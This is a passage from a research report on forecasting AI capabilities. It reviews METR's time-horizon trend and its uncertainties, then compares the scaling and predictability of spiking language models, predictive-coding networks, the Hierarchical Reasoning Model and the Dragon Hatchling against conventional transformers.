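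Ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute with roughly half the error of existing methods, a useful gain, though the range is modest. The Delphi forecast covered a thousandfold range, but only for one model family on one benchmark.

### The overall trend

A forecast can also cover the progress of a whole field, where each new system may use a different design, more compute and better training. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks this progress, mainly in software work, with a measure called the *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of any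 length, measured in the person's time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about one hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four months. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table extends the seven-month and four-month trends over the 20 months between the two dates.

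| Assumption in March 2025 | Implied horizon in November 2026 | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 1 hour | 27 times too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | About 7 hours | Nearly 4 times too low |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | About 1.2 times too high |

The fast trend gave a very good forecast, and even the slow one was far better than assuming no progress. But in March 2025 nobody could be sure which to use. The slow trend was based on six years of data and the fast one on much less. A cautious forecaster might have given a range of 7 to 32 hours, which would have been correct but wide.

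Evidence for the faster trend built up over the following months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 historically. He had also seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, which might have taken the horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, progress sped up without any very large jump, despite much bigger training runs.

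Experts who departed from the trend did not clearly do better. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th percentile). Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original prediction. But METR had introduced harder tasks by then, and the revised guess was about tasks like the old ones, so it isn't fully comparable with the November figure.

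Individual estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January 2026 estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors this large, the difference between 27 and 32 hours in the table means very little.

Most of the trouble comes from long tasks, because METR had few of them and testing people on them is expensive. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Then in March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May the best models were doing so well that METR called any reading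 above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

The growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizon estimates themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, and METR has not released the data needed to check this.

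Changing the tasks can also alter the slope, as the drop in doubling time from 109 days to 89 shows. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours was measured across different sets of tasks, so part of it may reflect the change in tasks. The rise equals a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the 3.6 months in the November report.

A steady trend in hours may also hide uneven progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond thirty minutes difficulty rose steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

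The trend is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend also comes mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November work included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differ widely from field to field, so a forecast of software ability is a poor substitute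 for a forecast of general ability.

### The standard for brain-inspired AI

Wang and colleagues forecast the loss of conventional designs over a tenfold increase in compute with about a tenth of the error of a naive forecast. For a brain-inspired network's loss to be more predictable, the forecast error would have to be an even smaller fraction of the naive error.

Single tasks leave more room for improvement. A brain-inspired design would have an advantage if it scaled smoothly on clearly more than 18 of the same 46 tasks, provided the researchers used the same training text, validation text and question formats. A stricter test would compare forecast errors directly. The brain-inspired design would then have to beat a median error of 4.3 percentage points and, for the Delphi forecast, an eighth of the naive error over a thousandfold increase in compute. Researchers would need to use hints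 and proxy metrics for both designs, since an ordinary curve would make either one look less predictable than it is.

For the overall trend, forecasts of brain-inspired AI would have to beat a 20-month forecast of conventional AI that was nearly four times too low under one reasonable assumption and close to correct under another. A fair test would need a series of successive brain-inspired systems and a forecast recorded before the last of them arrived, so one emulation, however capable, would not be enough.

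Conventional AI seems hardest to forecast in its ability profile, where GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks give a rough baseline. If the order of difficulty for a brain-inspired system were roughly the same as for people, how hard people find a task would predict the system's performance better than it predicts GPT-5's. A perfect match is too strict a target, because people also differ in which two-hour tasks they can do. A sensible benchmark is how well some people's completion times predict another person's successes and failures.

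## Comparing spiking and conventional language models

Spiking language models are the easiest brain-inspired networks to test against this standard, because they learn from the same text as conventional models and are scored with the same measure of loss. In October 2026 Saunders and colleagues published the first compute-optimal scaling study of a spiking language model, and trained two conventional designs alongside it. Spiking language models take less from the brain than their name suggests, which limits how much the results reveal about brain-inspired AI.

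### The neuron and its training

Besides sending all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, a spiking neuron has a memory. Its internal state, called the membrane potential after the voltage across a real neuron's membrane, rises with each input and leaks away between inputs. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the potential drops back to zero. This is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SpikeGPT*, used it to build the model family that the scaling study tests. With their settings for the threshold and reset, its equations are:

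$$U_t = (1-\beta)\,H_{t-1} + \beta\,Y_t$$

$$S_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } U_t \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad H_t = U_t\,(1-S_t)$$

Here *Y* is the input at step *t*, *U* is the potential, *S* is the output and *H* is the potential left over after any spike. In SpikeGPT each step is one token of text, and β is 0.5, so half the old potential leaks away at every step. With a constant input of 1.2, the potential rises to 0.60, 0.90 and then 1.05, and the neuron spikes on every third step. With an input of 1.6 it spikes on every second step, and with an input of 0.9 the potential approaches 0.9 and the neuron never spikes.

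Spiking neurons are hard to train because their output is all-or-nothing. Conventional networks learn by backpropagation, which works backward from the output to calculate how much the loss would change if each connection strength changed slightly. The calculation multiplies the slopes of all the steps between the connection and the loss. A spiking neuron's output has a slope of zero almost everywhere, since moving the potential from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the output, and at the threshold itself the slope is undefined. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the connections leading to that neuron receive no correction.

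Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the usual remedy. When the network processes text, its neurons still send all-or-nothing spikes. During the backward calculation, the training program replaces the step's slope with that of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient. SpikeGPT uses

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

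where *x* is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α sets how narrow the curve is. If α is 2, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.91 for a neuron with a potential of 0.9, and 0.09 for one with a potential of 0. Connections into a neuron that almost fired therefore get nearly the full correction, and connections into a quiet one get little. The corrections are biased, because they follow a curve that the network doesn't actually use. They work well in practice all the same, and Neftci and colleagues conclude from the variety of curves in use that the exact shape isn't crucial.

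The neuron model resembles biology reasonably well, but the training method does not. To backpropagate through a sequence, the program must store the state of every neuron at every step and then send errors backward through time, which a brain could do only approximately at best. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), an audit of the biological basis of different network designs, rates the grounding of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron as strong and that of surrogate-gradient learning as weak, because engineers choose the surrogate for convenience. SpikeGPT also doesn't use spikes throughout. *SpikeDecoder* (2026) points out that SpikeGPT still performs ordinary multiplications in several places, and its last layer turns continuous numbers into probabilities using softmax, as transformers do.

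The model uses brain-like signals but is otherwise a conventional language model. It learns the same task from the same text as conventional models, by much the same procedure. A scaling study of it tests one feature borrowed from the brain.

### Three designs on the same text

SpikeGPT builds on RWKV, a design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly. Saunders and colleagues compared a spiking RWKV model with a transformer and with a dense RWKV model, which passes continuous values. The gap between the transformer and dense RWKV is the performance lost by using RWKV, and the gap between dense and spiking RWKV is the performance lost by using spikes.

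The researchers trained spiking models of four or five sizes at each of four compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, to find the compute-optimal model for each budget. At 10¹⁸ operations, for example, the loss was 3.70 nats with 58 million parameters, 3.44 with 139 million and 3.56 with 376 million. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best loss, then did the same for the two conventional designs. Every run used educational web pages from the FineWeb-EDU collection, with the same batch size and evaluation. They tuned only the learning rate separately for each design.

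| Compute (operations) | Transformer | Dense RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Cost of RWKV | Cost of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

Using RWKV adds about 0.16 nats of loss across the range of budgets, while the loss added by spikes falls by a third. The spiking model has a higher loss than both conventional designs at every budget, but a higher loss does not necessarily make a design harder to forecast.

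When all parameters are counted, the exponent for the best size of a spiking model is 0.556, close to the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers. With ten times more compute, the best spiking model should therefore be about 3.6 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times more text. The exponent is still uncertain, because it was 0.454 with two budgets and 0.537 with three. Despite the similar exponents, the best spiking models had only 3.5 to 5.5 training tokens per parameter, whereas the rule of thumb for transformers is 20.

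The steady fall in the extra loss from spikes is doubtful because it depends on two questionable numbers. Another table in the paper, of the best model size for each budget, gives the spiking model's losses at the two middle budgets as 3.441 and 3.256, instead of 3.482 and 3.296. The individual runs support the lower figures. The best run at 10¹⁸ operations had a loss of 3.441, and the lowest point of a curve through the runs should not be 0.04 nats above one of them. With the lower figures, the extra loss across the four budgets is 0.338, 0.264, 0.226 and 0.227, so it falls at first and then levels off.

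This would change any forecast of how spiking models will compare with conventional ones. If the gap in loss kept shrinking at the reported rate of about 0.075 nats for each tenfold increase in compute, it would disappear at around 10²² operations, roughly the budget of the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier Chinchilla table. The lower figures give no reason to expect that. The researchers say it is untested whether the gap keeps shrinking at larger scale.

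The gap in loss between spiking and conventional models also depends on how much of the network has to communicate in spikes. In *SymbolicLight V1*, Liu (2026) trained a 194-million-parameter hybrid that uses spikes for some calculations and continuous values for the rest. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, was 7.7% higher than that of a slightly larger GPT-2 transformer trained on the same text. This is a gap in loss of 0.07 nats, compared with about 0.4 nats between the spiking RWKV model and the transformer at a similar budget. Liu had not verified that the evaluation text was absent from the training data. The comparison covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the hybrid's loss is easy to extrapolate.

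### Forecasting the fourth budget

Saunders and colleagues did not test how well each design's loss could be forecast, but their published losses allow a small test. The following errors were calculated for this report. For each design, a pure power law fitted to the losses at the three smaller compute budgets gives a forecast for 10¹⁹ operations. For the transformer, the predicted loss falls by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, and the forecast is 2.721 nats, which is 0.050 too high. The naive forecast assumes that the loss stays at its third-budget value.

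| Design | Forecast | Measured | Error | Error as a share of the naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.721 | 2.671 | +0.050 | 24% |
| Dense RWKV | 2.867 | 2.835 | +0.032 | 16% |
| Spiking RWKV, losses from the comparison of designs | 3.102 | 3.061 | +0.041 | 17% |
| Spiking RWKV, losses from the list of best sizes | 3.039 | 3.062 | −0.023 | 12% |

With the losses from the comparison of designs, the spiking model's error lies between those of the two conventional designs, and as a share of the naive error it is almost the same as dense RWKV's. With the losses from the list of best sizes, the spiking model has the smallest error of the three. The ranking therefore depends on which of the paper's two inconsistent sets of losses is used. Even the largest error is less than 2% of the measured loss.

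The conventional results also look a little irregular. The transformer's loss fell by 0.28 nats per tenfold increase in compute between the second and third budgets, and by 0.40 between the third and fourth, whereas under a scaling law the improvement would slow down. The researchers trained each conventional configuration with only one random seed. When they repeated four of the spiking configurations with other seeds, the loss varied by no more than 0.003 nats, so variation between seeds may not be enough to explain the irregularity. Another possible cause is an imprecise estimate of the best size or learning rate at one of the budgets. In either case, part of the transformer's larger error probably comes from the experiment rather than the design.

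This test also covers barely more than a threefold increase in compute, and three points are too few to fit a curve with a floor.

### The run at 10²⁰ operations

In their own longer-range forecast, Saunders and colleagues extrapolated the spiking model's loss to 10²⁰ operations, ten times their largest budget, and predicted 2.74 nats. They then trained a model of the recommended size, 2.44 billion parameters, on 7.1 billion tokens of text and measured a loss of 2.76 nats.

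That is a good forecast. A naive forecast of no improvement would have been 0.30 nats too high, more than ten times the actual error. The ArchSpace forecasts for conventional designs, which covered a similar range, had errors of about a tenth of the naive error. On this evidence, the loss of a spiking language model is about as predictable as that of a conventional one over a tenfold increase in compute. But the spiking result comes from a single run, and the researchers trained neither of the conventional designs at that budget.

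The result also depends on which curve is fitted, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced the 2.74. The next table, also a new calculation, shows four curves fitted to the losses in the paper's list of best sizes. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same number of nats.

| Curve | Forecast at 10²⁰ operations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the logarithm of compute | 2.63 | −0.13 |
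| Pure power law | 2.70 | −0.06 |
| Power law with a floor of 1.7 nats | 2.76 | 0.00 |
| Power law with a floor of 2.6 nats | 2.87 | +0.11 |

All four curves pass within 0.03 nats of every point used to fit them, but their forecasts differ by up to 0.24 nats, which is 80% of the 0.30 nats by which the loss actually fell.

A floor of 1.7 gives an almost perfect forecast, and someone could have chosen it in advance because it is close to the original Chinchilla value. But the Chinchilla value comes from different text and a different tokenizer, so the forecast's accuracy is partly luck. The researchers' own fit of loss to model size and data puts the floor at 2.6 to 2.8 nats, which would have made a forecast too pessimistic. A floor that high can't be a property of the text, because the transformer had already reached a loss of 2.67 on the same text. The researchers warn that 19 runs are too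 few to estimate the fit's five constants reliably.

A budget of 10²⁰ operations is also small, slightly less than the smallest in the Chinchilla table. Budgets for large language models are at least thousands of times larger. The study reports no task scores, so it leaves out the area where a brain-inspired design has more room to do better.

### Why the loss curves look alike

Using spikes raised the loss but did not make it clearly easier or harder to extrapolate. This may be because the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on the text and the training, so changing how the neurons communicate would have little effect on it.

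Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, work out how the loss should fall with more data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. At a distance of *n* tokens, its strength is roughly *n*<sup>−β</sup>. (This β is unrelated to the leak in the neuron.) A training set of *P* tokens also contains chance patterns with a strength of about 1/√*P*, and a network can't learn from a link that is weaker than this noise. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance at which earlier tokens are useful:

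$$n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The second property is how much the next token's uncertainty falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>. If the network makes good use of all the context within its reach, its loss above the floor is this remaining uncertainty at distance *n*\*:

$$L - L_{\infty} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

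For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These give an exponent of 0.185, which means that ten times as much text makes the useful context about 3.7 times longer and removes about 35% of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141, and the same increase removes about 28%. The researchers then trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style transformers on the two collections, and the measured curves matched these slopes well, although the exponents had not been fitted to them. The useful contexts in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens long, so nobody yet knows whether the theory holds for the largest models.

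The formula includes no property of the network, so design matters only through the assumption that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition and suggest that many deep designs may meet it. Designs that meet it would share the same exponents on a given text, though some would have a higher loss by a constant factor.

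They did not test spiking networks, but the losses in the scaling study fit this picture fairly well. If the floor is 1.7 nats, the spiking model's loss above the floor is 1.20 times that of dense RWKV at both the smallest and largest budgets. In between, the ratio is about 1.20 with one set of published losses and 1.17 to 1.18 with the other. A constant ratio would also explain why the loss added by spikes shrinks in nats, since it would be a fixed share of a falling quantity. By contrast, the loss added by using RWKV instead of a transformer stays near 0.16 nats as the loss falls, as if RWKV had a higher floor. These patterns are not conclusive, because they rest on four points and an assumed floor.

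In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) also argue that the exponents are fixed, but they attribute this mostly to features that current language models share. One is the output softmax, which makes progress slow in a regular way when a model learns sharply peaked probabilities. Others are the crowding of many concepts into a limited number of dimensions and the averaging of errors across layers. Together these imply that the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −1/6, while details of design and data change only the coefficients.

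Spiking RWKV keeps the softmax, so it might belong to the same class. With the exponent set to 1/6 and the floor fitted to the four budgets, the forecast at 10²⁰ operations is 2.81 nats, 0.05 too high. The pure power law's forecast is too low by about the same amount. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models.

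Experiments on artificial data complicate the idea that scaling laws come from patterns in language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) linked about 8,000 points at random, generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbor, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law, and the correlation between two steps fades exponentially with the distance between them. The loss still fell toward a floor along a power law, both as the models grew and as the data grew. For data growth, the power-law fit had about a 24th of the squared error of the best exponential fit.

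The type of data still affected the exponents. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on text generated from word-pair statistics alone, on text generated by one- and two-layer language models, and on web text. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 on the simplest text to about 0.50 on web text, while the exponent for the amount of data changed much less.

All of these networks were transformers, so the experiments are not direct evidence about other designs, but they do suggest another way design might affect scaling. Barkeshli and colleagues propose that a larger network may have more good solutions that training can easily reach, so training finds one in fewer steps. They add that a better training procedure could change the scaling laws substantially if it helped some model sizes more than others. If so, replacing true slopes with surrogate ones could alter a spiking model's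 scaling curve, and a learning rule closer to the brain's could alter it more.

The theories also differ on the exponent for data, which is 0.14 to 0.19 in the work of Cagnetta and colleagues, one third according to Liu and Gore, and around 0.4 for the small transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on web text. Different training text probably explains some of this, and the treatment of the floor may explain more. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can cut a fitted exponent by more than half. The same happens with the spiking model's losses, where the compute exponent is 0.11 with a floor of 1.7 and 0.05 without one.

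In some cases, design does change the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper that also reviews such comparisons, cites networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physical space built in had different exponents from networks without them. In another example, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned an artificial language with nested structure faster than transformers because the filters suited the way its phrases were built.

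In both examples, the design built in knowledge of the problem that other networks had to learn from data. Using spikes builds in no comparable knowledge of language. If these theories are broadly right, a spiking network trained by backpropagation on ordinary text should be about as predictable in its loss as a transformer, and the limited evidence so far is consistent with that.

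## Testing other brain-inspired designs

Besides spikes, engineers have copied how the brain might learn, how it divides work between fast and slow circuits, and how its connections strengthen with use. No one appears to have published the most relevant test for any of these designs, which is to forecast a larger system's performance from smaller ones. The lack of such forecasts isn't evidence that the designs grow irregularly. We can still examine how far researchers have scaled each design and whether the brain-inspired part produced the gains.

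### Learning without backpropagation

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with biology because the correction to one connection depends on all the connections between it and the output, and a synapse has no known way of receiving that information. Steven Byrnes, whose forecast is discussed later, expects the brain's learning rule to be the part of the brain that future brain-like AGI copies.

Predictive coding is a rule that needs only local information. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next layer, and training reduces the errors in these predictions. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, call the total error the network's energy. Without the optional scaling factors and shortcuts between layers, it is

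$$F = \sum_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_\ell - W_\ell\,\phi(z_{\ell-1})\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the activity of each layer, *W* is the set of connections leading into it and φ is each unit's response to its input. For each training example, the program fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer. It then adjusts the activities in between until the energy stops falling. Finally, it changes each connection to reduce the error that remains at its receiving end.

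Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two connections of strength 1, and φ leaves its input unchanged. The input is 1 and the correct output is 2, but the network outputs 1. Backpropagation gives a correction of 1 for each connection. In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at 1.5, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 2 needed for the correct output, which leaves an error of 0.5 on each side. Each correction is the error multiplied by the activity of the sending unit, so the corrections are 0.5 for the first connection and 0.75 for the second. Both methods strengthen both connections, but by different amounts.

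Two brain-like learning rules did badly in an early test on a large dataset. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random connections, and target propagation, which uses learned backward connections to give each layer a target activity. Some versions came close to backpropagation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, backpropagation got 71% of the test images wrong, feedback alignment 93% and the best version of target propagation 98%. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong.

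Nobody could have predicted such a large gap from the first two datasets. But both the task and the network changed from one dataset to the next, so the results don't form a scaling curve. Bartunov and colleagues suspected that deeper networks needed more careful tuning and thought it was too early to give up on target propagation. The title of a November 2018 paper was more hopeful: *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets*.

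Predictive coding has also been hard to scale. In deep networks, the activities settle very slowly, and the signal can vanish or explode on its first pass through the layers. μPC, a version of predictive coding, fixes the vanishing or exploding signal by scaling down each hidden layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth. The factor is about 1/256 for a network 512 units wide and 128 layers deep. Innocenti and colleagues used μPC to train networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe no one had done before with a local learning rule. The 128-layer network reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset made of clothing images, in fewer than fifteen.

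The 2018 methods also did well on easy datasets like these, so the results don't show how μPC would do on harder ones. Getting these results also took more computation than the number of passes suggests, because the researchers used as many settling steps as there were hidden layers. With a single settling step, performance got worse as the networks got deeper.

μPC does allow one kind of forecast. The best learning rates for a small network also worked for wider and deeper ones, and the researchers tuned an 8-layer network to find the settings for the 128-layer Fashion-MNIST run. This forecasts the right settings rather than the resulting performance, but it would make a scaling study easier, since poor tuning at some sizes distorts the curve.

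No such study seems to exist for predictive coding on language or large image collections. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis that includes the μPC work, calls that work a "first step" toward more complex designs. Innocenti and colleagues proved that μPC computes the same corrections as backpropagation in a simplified linear network much wider than it is deep, so its loss there would be exactly as predictable as a conventional network's. The proof does not explain their results, because their deepest networks were only four times wider than deep, and in linear networks the match with backpropagation weakened during training.

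### Fast and slow modules

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, borrows an arrangement of circuits instead of a learning rule. Higher areas of the brain's cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, and feedback connections let the two refine each other's activity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, imitate this with two modules, a fast one called L and a slow one called H:

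$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here *x* is the problem and each *z* is a module's internal state. The fast module (L) updates several times while the slow state stays fixed. The slow module (H) then updates once, which gives the fast module a new context. With two cycles of three fast steps, the order is L, L, L, H, L, L, L, H. An outer loop can repeat this process to refine the answer, and a learned signal determines when to stop. Both modules are ordinary transformer blocks, trained by backpropagation through only the last step of each.

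HRM, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. It also scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Sapient's researchers reported that this was more than twice the score of a transformer trained the same way. But they introduced the two-speed design and the learned stopping mechanism together, so the comparison could not show which one helped.

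ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM's parts separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It used ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributed. Before the ablations, HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, so its ability was real. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with a single transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two were level when the outer loop ran only once. Even that gap may overstate the hierarchy's value, because HRM used more compute and nobody had tuned the transformer.

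The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement during training added 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Sapient's researchers say this feedback is also inspired by the brain, so the ablation did not remove every brain-inspired feature. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, a conventional design, already had a similar loop and stopping mechanism.

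When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the example grids. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier is new to it. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 449 million parameters in the table of identifiers, in addition to the 27 million in the network. A scaling curve for HRM would depend heavily on whether its size included the table.

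The model somewhat resembles a real brain. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's activity varied along about 90 effective dimensions and the fast module's along about 30. This ratio of 3 is fairly close to the 2.25 that Sapient's researchers give for higher and lower areas of mouse cortex, and an untrained network shows no such difference between modules. The researchers call this evidence correlational. A model could resemble the brain in this way and still improve irregularly with size.

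Later work has both simplified and enlarged HRM. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a fast and a slow state but uses one small network to update both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists TRM's score as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, not counting its table of identifiers. So separate fast and slow networks aren't necessary for a good score, though two speeds of updating might still help. Neri and colleagues tested that idea by adding one more state to HRM, TRM and a related design, which updates less often than the fast one. The extra state gave no consistent benefit, but they trained the models so little that every version solved almost no puzzles, so the test was inconclusive.

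In May 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues published the larger version in *HRM-Text*, which trained language models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Training the 1-billion-parameter model took about 10²¹ operations, ten times as many as the biggest run in the spiking study. The researchers compared it with a transformer of the same size, trained with the same compute, under three training methods. The table gives scores on MMLU, the broad exam-style test.

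| Training method | Transformer | HRM | HRM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the question and the answer | 40.6 | 43.7 | 3.1 |
| Predict only the answer | 47.7 | 50.6 | 2.9 |
| Predict only the answer, with each word of the question able to draw on the whole question | 53.2 | 60.7 | 7.6 |

The best HRM scores about 20 points higher than the weakest transformer, but roughly 13 of those points come from changes to the training method that also help an ordinary transformer. The architecture's contribution more than doubles in the last row, so it depends on the rest of the design. It can even be negative, as on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where HRM scored 67% and the transformer 77% with the second method.

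A plain transformer lacks both the hierarchy and the repeated use of layers, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A looped transformer is a better control because it reuses its layers but has no fast and slow modules. At nearly equal compute, HRM scored 82.2 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, while the looped transformer scored 76.2 and RINS, another design that reuses its layers, scored 79.9. This is better evidence for the hierarchy than ARC Prize found, but it comes from one HRM checkpoint, and HRM's lead over RINS is small.

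*HRM-Text* gives little evidence about predictability. The larger of its two HRM models scored 84.5 on GSM8K and the smaller 78.4, but any curve with two adjustable constants can pass through two points. The paper includes no forecast and leaves larger models to future work. The researchers also trained two sizes of TRM, giving the larger one fewer repetitions to keep compute equal. Its training was unstable, and it scored 67.6 on GSM8K, compared with 78.5 for the smaller one. A forecast based on parameter count alone would have been wrong about which model scored higher, so a scaling law for these designs probably needs the number of repetitions as a separate input.

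### Synapses as working memory

The Dragon Hatchling comes with its own argument for predictability. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, work at the AI company Pathway and describe a language model made of many simple neurons that interact through their connections. Their starting point is Hebbian learning, the idea that a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. While the model reads, it repeats two operations:

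1. Each active neuron passes activity to others in proportion to the strength of the connections between them.
2. When one neuron's activity precedes another's, the connection between them grows by the product of the two activities.

For example, if the activities are 0.5 and 0.4, the connection grows by 0.2, and the first neuron activates the second more strongly the next time it fires. These changing connections serve as working memory for the current text. A separate set of connections holds what the model learned in training and stays fixed while the model processes text. The version that Pathway trained implements the Hebbian memory as linear attention, which some conventional language models also use.

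If the behavior of Dragon Hatchling models approached a limit as their number of neurons grew, all sufficiently large models would act much alike. Developers could then use short tests to forecast how a larger model would behave on a longer task. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the average behavior of a very large number of molecules is stable.

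This would be valuable, but the argument depends on the limit existing, and Kosowski and colleagues present a full theory of it as a goal. Conventional networks also have useful large-size theories. One of them lets developers tune a small conventional network and reuse the settings on a larger one, and μPC took its scaling factors from that theory. Even if the limit exists, the argument is about whether a model stays reliable over a long task, not which abilities a larger model would gain.

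The researchers trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On a translation task, a variant with extra gates matched a GPT-style transformer at every size tested. They enlarged their own models by adding neurons, without changing any other settings. To enlarge the transformer, they had to increase both its width and depth and separately tune dropout, a technique that limits overfitting. Having only one dimension to enlarge should make a scaling study simpler.

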